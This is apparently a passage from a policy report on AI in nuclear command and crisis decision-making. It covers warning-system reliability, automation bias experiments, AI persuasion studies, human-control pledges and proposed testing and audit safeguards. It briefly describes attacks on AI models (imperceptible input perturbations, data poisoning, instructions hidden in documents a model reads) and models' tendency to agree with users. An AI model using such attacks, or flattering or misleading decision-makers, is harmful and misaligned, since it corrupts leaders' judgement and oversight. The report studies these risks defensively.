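|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

The same alarm can be almost meaningless in a quiet week and very serious in a war. This is a reason to feed intelligence about an adversary's readiness into the software, but doing so creates another chance to count the same evidence twice. If the software has already raised its estimate because of a crisis over Taiwan, and the president then raises it further for the same reason, the final figure will be too high. The software should therefore show what went into its estimate. The table also assumes that false alarms are no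 more common in a crisis than at other times, but jamming and unusual military activity could make them more common.

### Rare attacks and deliberate deception

AI learns from examples, but there are no real examples of a large nuclear attack. Chatham House warns that a system trained on other crises could miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, because data from peacetime and from crises differ so much. Sensors have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so a model can learn what a launch looks like. But it would need simulations to learn what an attack looks like, and those contain their designers' guesses about how the enemy would behave.

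AI warning systems are hard to test. To be 95% confident that a detector gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They can speed this up by replaying old data, but old data won't include a new weapon or an enemy that is trying to fool the system. Conventional air defences still go wrong, even though militaries can test them far more often. The US Patriot system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 while people were supervising it.

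An enemy might want to hide a real attack, fake one or make officers distrust their screens. The 2025 Federation of American Scientists report describes two general weaknesses of AI that an enemy could exploit. Changes to an input that are too slight for a person to notice can make a model misclassify it. Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which is known as data poisoning. The United States is also replacing analogue equipment in its nuclear command system with digital equipment, which Hays says brings new vulnerabilities to cyber attack and electronic interference.

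The false-alarm rates in the calculation above don't apply to deception, because an enemy can choose when to attempt it. A detector that is wrong once in 1,000 ordinary days could be wrong every time someone who knows how to fool it tries to. Two independent sensors offer good protection, since the enemy would have to deceive both in the same way at the same moment. But if a single AI model interprets both, deceiving the model may be enough. Officers therefore need direct access to each sensor's readings, without AI interpretation, and enough practice to understand them.

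Suspicion of warning data can be dangerous even if the data is sound. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* argues that leaders who think somebody has manipulated their data may feel pushed to act quickly, for fear of being paralysed. They could instead ignore a real warning.

Vaddi thinks scholars may pay a little too much attention to fake information in nuclear decisions, given how slowly AI is entering this work. McGuire adds in the ChinaTalk interview that AI can also help identify fakes. That help is more useful with a forged video, which analysts can examine for an hour, than in a missile warning, when they have only a few minutes to use AI to check for deception.

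### Exercises that could measure the effect

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes an April 2025 workshop in which more than 60 officials, technical experts and others worked through a scenario about AI in nuclear command. Workshops like this are good for finding risks that nobody had thought of. To find out whether AI gives leaders more time, researchers would also need to compare teams that have it with teams that don't.

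Researchers could recruit former officers and officials and present them with a mix of simulated attacks, sensor faults and deliberate deception. One group would use today's tools, a second would have AI as well, and a third would use today's tools under a rule that nobody may recommend a launch before radar data arrives. The third group would test whether changing the procedure works better than adding software. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants evaluators to test false alarms, manipulation and the performance of people and AI together, in realistic conditions.

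Researchers should record when the leader first hears of the warning, when the leader decides, and whether the decision is right. They should also note how often anyone asks for the original sensor data, because deferring to the AI could cancel out its benefits.

Changes in timing would be fairly easy to detect. If decision times typically vary by about three minutes, some 35 runs per group would usually be enough to find a two-minute difference. Detecting changes in error rates would take more data. To show that AI cuts wrong launch recommendations from 20% of false alarms to 10%, each group would need to face about 200 false alarms. That is expensive but possible, especially if each team plays several scenarios.

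Governments could learn more from the records of their own warning centres, which presumably log how long officers take to assess an alert and what resolves it. AI could save a lot of time if officers spend most of it combining data, but it would save very little if they mostly wait for a radar or for somebody to answer the phone.

The most revealing result would be how long leaders took to decide after hearing of the warning. If leaders with AI heard three minutes earlier but decided at the same moment as before, they would have gained three minutes to think. If they also decided three minutes earlier, the AI would have sped up the process without giving them more time to think.

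## Whether leaders would judge AI advice independently in a crisis

In recent experiments, Israeli military personnel trusted AI targeting advice less than advice from people, and US officer cadets rarely followed AI advice that they could see was wrong. But the participants knew when the advice came from AI. A president who never uses a chatbot might still rely on AI without knowing it, if staff used it to prepare most of the president's briefing papers.

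### A crisis in which the president never asks a chatbot

In a hypothetical crisis, Russian and Lithuanian troops have been fighting for three days on the border of Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Satellite images show lorries leaving a nuclear storage site there. The US president, who distrusts chatbots and reads only paper, has to decide by evening how to respond.

1. At noon, an intelligence agency uses an LLM to condense 400 reports into two pages. One report notes that the guards who normally travel with Russian warheads have stayed in their barracks. The LLM leaves this out and writes that Russia "appears to be moving nuclear warheads".
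2. At two o'clock, military planners feed the summary into a planning tool, which ranks six responses. It treats the movement of warheads as a fact, so putting US nuclear bombers on alert comes first and a private call to Moscow comes fifth.
3. At four, an aide has an LLM draft talking points for the top three options.
4. At five, the national security adviser goes through the talking points with the president, who puts the bombers on alert.

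Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that AI decision support software has escaped scrutiny because of a flawed assumption that it preserves human judgement.

Everyone involved could still have checked something:

| Person | Can still check | Would find hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Each sentence of the summary against the original reports | What the summary leaves out |
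| Military planner | Fuel, flying times and available forces; how the ranking changes if the lorries carry no warheads | How Moscow would react |
| National security adviser | The three options that didn't make the list; whether any analyst disagrees | Whether the summary is complete |
| President | How sure the advisers are; what allies and Moscow say | Which sentences and rankings came from AI, unless somebody mentions it |

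The analyst is the person most likely to find the missing report but probably won't have time. Reading all 400 reports at three minutes each would take 20 hours. In two hours, one analyst could read 40 of them, which gives a one-in-ten chance of finding the report about the guards. Ten analysts could read all the reports in those two hours, so an agency that has cut its staff because of AI has also lost the best way to check the AI's work.

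A human analyst could also have left out the guards, but might remember them when the president asks how sure the agency is. If only the LLM has gone through all 400 reports, nobody in the room can remember the one that was left out. The LLM could probably find it within seconds, but only if someone thought to ask for evidence that the lorries are not carrying warheads.

### When an adviser or the president does ask

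Suppose the national security adviser is unsure and asks a commercial chatbot on a phone. The adviser can't lawfully type in classified reports, so the question describes the crisis in general terms. The chatbot then has even less information than the two-page summary, and its answer may change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next.

An adviser who consults an AI model can test its answer by asking again in a new conversation, trying a second model, or rewording the question to remove any hint of a preferred option. The president can't run these checks if the adviser presents the answer as personal judgement. If the president consults the model directly, staff may never see the question, in which case they can't point out relevant information the model lacked.

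Models also tend to agree with the person asking. Myra Cheng and colleagues found this in conversations about personal conflicts, and in a crisis, a leader could mistake a model's agreement with their first instinct for independent advice. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model endorses 90% of good plans but also 70% of bad ones. A leader who thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being good should raise that estimate to only 56% after the model endorses it. An endorsement from a human adviser who endorses 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones should raise it to 73%.

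An objection from the same model would be much more informative, because the model rarely objects. It rejects 10% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, so an objection should lower the leader's estimate of the chance that the plan is good from 50% to 25%. A leader can also test for flattery by asking twice, once as a supporter of the plan and once as an opponent. If the model agrees with the leader both times, its answers provide no evidence about whether the plan is good.

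### Who follows AI into a mistake

Automation bias can lead a person to take a wrong action because a machine recommended it, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong and described its source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

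People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The 16% figure is less certain than the other two because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

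Future officers were less likely than similar members of the public to follow wrong AI advice. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

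Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine possible versions of a round, so cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted AI.

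*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest test with serving personnel and used a more realistic task. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could kill many civilians, despite widespread fears of automation bias. One of the researchers warns in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that people repeat the claim about automation bias in targeting so often that it could become conventional wisdom without evidence.

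However, participants in an experiment may be more careful than they would be at work. When Schneier posted the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader raised this objection and pointed to Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers have said that people sometimes checked a Lavender target for only 20 seconds before approving a strike. The European Leadership Network notes that their account remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the pattern of strikes reflected the level of certainty that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the officers were following a policy that left them little to judge, rather than deferring to a machine.

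None of these people closely resembles a president's inner circle. The cadets were about 23 years old and identified aircraft from a printed guide. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior officers, at the Army and Naval War Colleges, on what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. These officers and decisions are closer to those in a nuclear crisis, but the survey did not test whether the officers would notice an error in a briefing.

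More importantly, wariness of AI helps only if people know they are dealing with it. In the Kaliningrad example, the president hears from a trusted adviser, who heard from a trusted agency. The Israeli results give no reason to expect extra caution in that situation, and might even suggest less, since those participants trusted human intelligence more.

### Experts who asked why

The best-known evidence that senior people would question AI comes from a Carnegie Endowment exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh, who ran the exercise, describe it in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024) as a workshop of technology and regional experts. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. Later accounts have instead called the exercise a wargame in which leaders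 delayed their decisions.

The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it gave the advice it did. They also wanted to compare that advice with what the people around the table recommended, so they had one more source to assess before they could trust it. Because this took time, Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow a decision down.

Supporters of wide use hope for this behaviour. But the organisers had invited these people to think about AI, there was no real crisis, and no comparison group worked without the assistant. A tired official with 20 minutes left might ask fewer questions.

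Workshop participants also raised the possibility that people might defer to the AI. One expert compared having AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that a junior analyst would hesitate to contradict a system that everyone else considers brilliant, and that the group would then settle on the machine's view. They also expect the department that owns the best system to gain influence. That will probably be the Pentagon, because it has the most money. An AI adviser that challenges the group's assumptions could instead break up a premature consensus.

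Leaders may also misjudge an adversary's actions because they know it uses AI. When the organisers supposed that China had taken humans out of part of its decision-making, the experts struggled to tell whether a Chinese move was deliberate. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. A leader who is sceptical of American AI could therefore still read too much intention into a Chinese malfunction.

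### Could AI talk an official into something?

AI can now persuade people in writing better than very good human persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. On British policy questions, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

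The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones.

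The effect on senior officials would probably be smaller. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to get the answer right, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. AI's advantage was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for the less informed), and a specialist on Russia knows far more about Russia than a typical participant knew about British policy. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI might not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts. A two-page limit on briefings would remove much of AI's advantage in volume.

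AI's influence on opinions fades, but too slowly to help in a crisis, when a president may have to decide the same evening. It fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later.

AI is probably more dangerous when it assists an adviser than when the president debates with it directly. Suppose one adviser wants to put the bombers on alert and another wants to call Moscow. If only the first uses AI to prepare, that adviser can answer every objection with several new facts, some of them wrong, and nobody will have time to check them all. The president would see a well-prepared, long-trusted adviser.

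### Training and explanations

Both sides of the debate recommend training. The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't show that training caused the cadets' better performance. The cadets were also better at the task when they practised it, getting 77% of answers right against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. They still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this, but their general background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Military training, motivation or West Point's selection of students could all explain the gap.

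A short course on AI could make officials worse at judging its advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, the most easily swayed people were those with some knowledge of AI, so a one-day introduction might turn a wary official into an overconfident one. This is only a possibility, because the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people through a course.

People make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is almost always right than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a review cited in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Officials may therefore give the least scrutiny to a planning tool that has worked perfectly for two years, even on the day it fails. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examined accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and US air defences, and concluded that even knowledgeable users can make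 obvious errors. They recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training. Exercises in which the AI is sometimes deliberately wrong would be a good start, because officials would get used to catching its errors.

It is harder to tell whether explanations help people judge AI advice. In the Israeli study, showing personnel more of the reasoning behind a recommendation made them less averse to the advice and led them to evaluate it more thoughtfully. That is useful if the advice is good. But if an explanation raised the share of correct recommendations that officers accept from 50% to 70%, and the share of wrong ones they accept by the same 20 percentage points, they would trust the system more without being any better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

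Hackenburg's results make this a serious worry, because extra claims persuaded people whether or not the claims were true. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. The most useful explanation would probably be one an official can check, such as a link to the satellite image or a list of reports that contradict the conclusion. In the Kaliningrad crisis, a paragraph on why the lorries looked suspicious would have made the mistake more convincing, while a list of contrary evidence could have exposed it.

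### When the machine is right

Leaders could also ignore a correct warning. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

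The case is awkward for critics of AI advice because the machine's information pointed towards restraint. Something similar could happen in a nuclear crisis if a frightened leader dismissed AI analysis indicating that a radar was faulty or that a missile movement matched an annual exercise. People also tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An institution may therefore worry more about an officer who follows bad AI advice than about one who ignores good advice, even when the harm is the same.

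The right amount of scepticism depends on how good the AI is and whether it advises escalation or restraint. If it recommends an alert, an official who doubts the advice can usually wait and look for more evidence. If it warns that an alert is based on a mistake, ignoring the warning could be more dangerous than heeding it. A rule that officials should be equally suspicious of all AI output would miss this difference.

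### An experiment with human teams

Experimental wargames could test this more directly. In a European Leadership Network article, Peter Rautenbach explains that researchers simplify a wargame so they can run it dozens or even hundreds of times and change one thing between runs, such as whether the players have AI support. Unlike a single survey question, several rounds of play let researchers watch how players form a judgement when information is incomplete.

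The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about the Taiwan Strait in December 2023. A human team playing the US National Security Council was proactive and at times aggressive, while generative AI gave more reactive and defensive recommendations. This suggests that AI advice could sometimes restrain people, but only if they listen to it. Comparing people with AI doesn't show how people would judge its advice. The tests with Israeli personnel and West Point cadets involved targets and aircraft rather than nuclear decisions.

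A decisive experiment would put teams of current or former officials through an invented nuclear crisis like the one over Kaliningrad. All teams would have the same 400 reports, and the researchers would assign each team at random to one of four arrangements:

- Human staff write the summary and rank the options.
- AI does this, and the papers say so.
- AI does this, and the papers appear to come from human staff.
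- The team gets the human staff's papers and can also question a chatbot.

The AI material would contain a serious error in half the games. In the other half, it would be correct but contradict what most officials would assume. The researchers would know whether the lorries in their invented crisis carried warheads, even though nobody can say for certain whether putting bombers on alert is the right decision. They could therefore measure how often teams accepted true claims and how often they accepted false ones. Teams with good judgement would accept true claims much more often than false ones.

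The most important comparison would be between teams given labelled AI papers and teams given unlabelled ones. If teams caught far more errors when the papers were labelled, disclosure would be an easy and effective safeguard. If they caught no more errors but rejected more correct claims, labelling would only make them more suspicious. To detect a fall in the share of errors accepted from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 93 games with an error in each group. If each team played four short crises with an error, about 24 teams per group might be enough, though researchers could need somewhat more because a team's games would resemble each other.

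Researchers should also run some games with a 20-minute deadline and others with a full day. If officials question AI advice carefully when they have a day but accept it without question when they have 20 minutes, the Carnegie workshop would be a better guide to how they would behave in a slow crisis than after a missile warning.

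## Whether rules and tests can keep AI in a supporting role

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to fire, so governments could still let AI write almost everything a leader reads before making it. Researchers have proposed safeguards for this earlier use of AI, but most would operate in secret inside a single government, where rivals could not check them.

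### What seven governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none from Israel or North Korea. None of the statements is a treaty. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have not yet formally renounced even algorithms that decide on their own to launch nuclear weapons.

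The last column below is an interpretation of how far each text covers the five uses of AI: drafting, research and intelligence summaries, war planning, warning, and crisis advice.

| Commitment | Key wording | Uses it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, joint paper (August 2022) | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning and crisis advice; perhaps intelligence summaries |
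| United States (May 2026) | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | The same |
| United States and China (November 2024) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | None directly, only the final decision |
| US law, section 1638 (fiscal year 2025) | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | None, only the carrying out of an order |
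| United Kingdom (June 2022) | "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | None clearly |
| China (November 2025) | Humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and control the weapons | None clearly |
| Russia (2026) | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Possibly all five, but too vague to tell |
| India (February 2026) | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Perhaps the approval of war plans, but not the work behind them |
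| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | None directly |

Pakistan has also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as have the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The blueprint repeats the 2022 wording about "informing" decisions, so Pakistan's combined commitments cover about as much as the Western ones.

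How much a human-in-the-loop rule restricts AI depends largely on how it treats "informing" a decision. In 2012 the Pentagon defined a human in the loop as an operator who must select and authorise specific targets. That definition makes sense for a missile, but an intelligence summary has no target to authorise. On a loose reading, a president who reads an AI-written summary before deciding is the human in the loop, while a strict reading would require somebody to check the summary first. The nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition that would settle the question.

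The US wording also changed between administrations. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version applies "in all cases" but no longer mentions individual actions. One person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording, whereas the old wording seems to require a person at every critical step. This interpretation may read too much into the edit, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as reaffirming the old policy.

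Both versions of the pledge cover only decisions to start or end nuclear use. In the hypothetical Kaliningrad crisis, the president put nuclear bombers on alert because an LLM had left out a report about Russian guards. The president hadn't decided to use a nuclear weapon, so the pledge wouldn't apply, even though Moscow might already be preparing a response.

Shanahan distinguishes authority over the nuclear forces from the NC3 systems that support it, which helps explain these gaps. He thinks the distinction matters more now because advanced AI can affect each differently. Most of the pledges protect the authority, but a summary or a ranked list of options reaches the leader through the supporting systems.

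Even governments that agree on the principle disagree about how to word it. Pakistan supports the phrase "meaningful human control", but Russia opposes using it in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. That objection is reasonable, but Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for humans is no clearer. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found limited clarity about both national positions and the basic terms.

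### What US law covers

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. This is narrower than the president's own pledge. An LLM could write the president's entire briefing without violating the principle, as long as an officer has to act before a missile can leave its silo. The section also gives inspectors little to enforce, because it is a statement of policy about what "should" happen.

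Congress added more general rules the following year. LawAI, an AI law research group, highlights a committee on the future of military AI, a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The framework could catch some bad tools before they reach a nuclear planner, but a model can pass a general assessment and still be unsuitable for interpreting a missile warning.

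More laws may follow. In July, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported on Senate proposals. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, which builds on versions from the committee and the House.

### Testing people and AI together

A test of the software alone can miss how people will use it. Suppose an LLM leaves an important fact out of 5% of its summaries. If a rested officer catches four in five of these omissions, the officer passes on 1% of the summaries with a serious gap. If an exhausted officer catches only one in five, that figure rises to 4%, even though the model's test score is the same.

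The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants evaluators to test the whole team, one use at a time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* sets out three kinds of test:

- How often does the model present false statements as fact? Public benchmarks measure this, but evaluators would need data like the secret material the model will work with.
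- How do operators behave with the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure?
- What happens when experts attack the system, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads?

STRATCOM would write the framework with the military research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads. STRATCOM would then apply it with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The proposal would also give DARPA and the AI office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in the US nuclear programme.

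The proposal assigns testing to two organisations that want the tools: the office behind GenAI.mil and STRATCOM, whose leaders have called for more AI. They also know the most about the technology and the operations, and STRATCOM would suffer most from a bad tool. But it would be safer to give another organisation the power to fail a system. DARPA or the warhead agency could do this, though the proposal gives them only an advisory role once testing begins.

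Thorough testing is slow. To be 95% confident that a team makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 cases with no serious mistakes. If each case takes two hours, ten teams working 40 hours a week would finish in 15 weeks. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take them almost three years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The military could keep using the tested version, but staff would by then have better models on their phones.

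Perry World House thinks people exaggerate this problem, since militaries adopt new technology much more slowly than companies develop it. GenAI.mil is a counterexample because it spread rapidly, but nuclear command will probably adopt AI more slowly. In early 2025, participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop said much of the US system wasn't modern enough to run AI, which gave the government time to write rules first. They knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI.

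### A new approval for each new task

The Federation's firebreaks, meant to stop function creep, would require a new review before a tool moves to more sensitive work. This is easy to enforce for software that does one job, such as predicting when a radar part will wear out. It is harder for an LLM, because an officer can use it to prepare an admiral's briefing on China just by typing a different question, without installing anything.

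A rule that limits AI to a supporting role would have to control information as well as software. A command could let an LLM read maintenance logs but block it from folders containing strike options. An officer who wanted its advice on those options would have to ask an administrator to give it access, and the request would leave a record. The officer could still describe the options to the LLM in general terms, but the restriction would make it harder for staff to casually expand its use beyond support work.

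In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls for nuclear-armed states to discuss a more technical kind of firebreak, in which automatic barriers in their command systems would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These barriers could work for commands to move or arm a weapon, which engineers can define precisely. They would work much less well for advice, because software can't easily recognise a misleading sentence in a briefing as a step towards war.

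Any approval rule will be hardest to follow in a crisis. A commander with a day to decide may have good reasons to use a tool that nobody has approved for the task, such as a model that can search thousands of intercepted messages overnight. People would be tempted to ignore a flat ban. The rule could instead allow an exception if a named official signs for it and the president's advisers know about it before they read the tool's results.

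### Recording what AI contributed

The Federation also calls for auditable lines of accountability, so that somebody can later work out who relied on what. For documents, this would mean storing the model's name and version, the question and sources it was given, and the changes people made afterwards.

In the Kaliningrad example, a record would show that the LLM had condensed 400 reports and that no analyst had read them all. The national security adviser would need to see only one line at the top of the summary, "AI selected these facts; a person has checked 40 of the 400 reports", to know to ask about the other 360.

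Readers would soon stop noticing a label that reads only "AI-assisted" if nearly every memo carried it because an LLM had corrected the spelling. A useful label would show whether the AI helped with wording, chose which facts to include, or made a recommendation. The label would also need to stay with any paragraph that staff copy into another document, which software could ensure more reliably than people.

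Records would be most valuable after a mistake, when investigators could check whether the model left out a report, the analyst deleted it or the agency never had it. The Federation wants ways to report such incidents and share them among operators, developers and evaluators. Staff would have to believe that reporting an incident honestly wouldn't end their careers. Keeping secret records is also a risk, because a spy who stole them would learn what worried the government and which evidence it had missed.

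### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review starts with the whole nuclear system rather than a single tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes these reviews as periodic and argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind past reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology.

A thorough review of AI's role might follow one warning from the satellite to the president. At each step, reviewers would ask whether AI had processed the information, what would happen if there was an error, and who could still notice it. This could uncover problems that testing each tool separately would miss. For example, the intelligence summary and the list of options might come from two well-tested tools that use the same underlying model and so could make the same mistake.

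Reviewers could also switch the AI off and see whether the staff could still do the work. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop worried that people would lose skills as they came to rely on machines, and might panic if the machines failed. In a paper for the Federation's 2026 roundtable, Panda writes that the people who run military AI should be reliable and capable. The United States already vets personnel in its nuclear forces through a Personnel Reliability Program. The programme has had lapses, but Panda considers the principle sound for AI in sensitive settings.

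The word "periodic" is a weakness because it would allow reviews as rare as every five years, and staff could adopt and replace several generations of AI between them. A sensible rule would also require a review whenever a new model began to contribute to warnings or nuclear options. A government can do all this without a treaty or a rival's consent, and it benefits from finding its own faults even if other governments don't look for theirs.

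### The pressure to move faster

These safeguards all take time, and the Pentagon has told its staff to hurry. Its January 2026 AI strategy is subtitled *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*. The Federation describes the strategy as "AI-First," treating adoption as a race, and sees a direct conflict between this approach and the view that slow decisions can calm a crisis.

The strategy covers the whole department, but Scharre and Depp found that the department gave AI in nuclear operations a low priority, so the pressure on nuclear work is probably indirect. Officers get used to fast new tools in their other work, and then a reviewer tells them to wait 15 weeks before using one in a nuclear exercise. The delay is hard to defend because the reviewer can only cite an accident that hasn't happened, while the officers can show that the tool would save them hours right away.

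Slow approval could also do harm by keeping a useful tool for detecting faulty sensors out of service. A fast review for low-risk tools would reduce some of this delay and leave evaluators more time for the dangerous ones.

### A reason to break the promise

Governments could also have a strategic reason to give machines more control over launches. A threat to fire nuclear weapons at a country that can fire back is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. That risk wouldn't stop a computer unless its programmers designed it to. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer might make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might by throwing away the steering wheel.

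*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. The researchers randomly varied the warning, which was either ambiguous, an explicit nuclear threat that humans would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system. They measured how willing participants were to give in and how likely participants thought nuclear use was if NATO ignored the warning.

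Explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones on both measures. The evidence that automation made threats more effective was weaker. All three samples provided some support, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the results "somewhat inconsistent". Their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, is less cautious, stating that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

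A survey of politicians is likely to produce some inconsistent results. The House of Commons has 650 members. Even if half of them had taken part, three equal groups would have had about 108 people each. Comparing groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations, but a smaller effect could easily appear in one measure and not in another.

Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see that country as more dangerous, favour more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. The public, but not the politicians, also thought an automated threat was more likely than a human one to lead to accidental nuclear use. Fear of an accident could deter a leader from automating, or it could be what the leader wants to create. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems,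 but they warn that states should prepare for a rival to consider one.

Participants in the experiment were told that the system was automated, whereas a real government would have to rely on Russia's claim to have automated its launches, which could be false. Automating them secretly would gain Russia nothing in a crisis, since a threat works only if the other side knows about it. To use automation as a threat, a state would have to openly break its promise of human control, or pretend to.

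A secret system could serve a different purpose, retaliation. The Soviet Union built one called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not contact the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. That officer was arguably a human in the loop, so Dead Hand might satisfy some of today's pledges even though a machine determined who could order a nuclear launch.

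The pressure to use AI for advice comes from the wish to save time and to keep up. Having AI write a leader's briefings gives a country no extra leverage over its rivals. For example, using an LLM to summarise the Russian president's intelligence reports would not make a rival surrender Estonia.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what a military does with its AI. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

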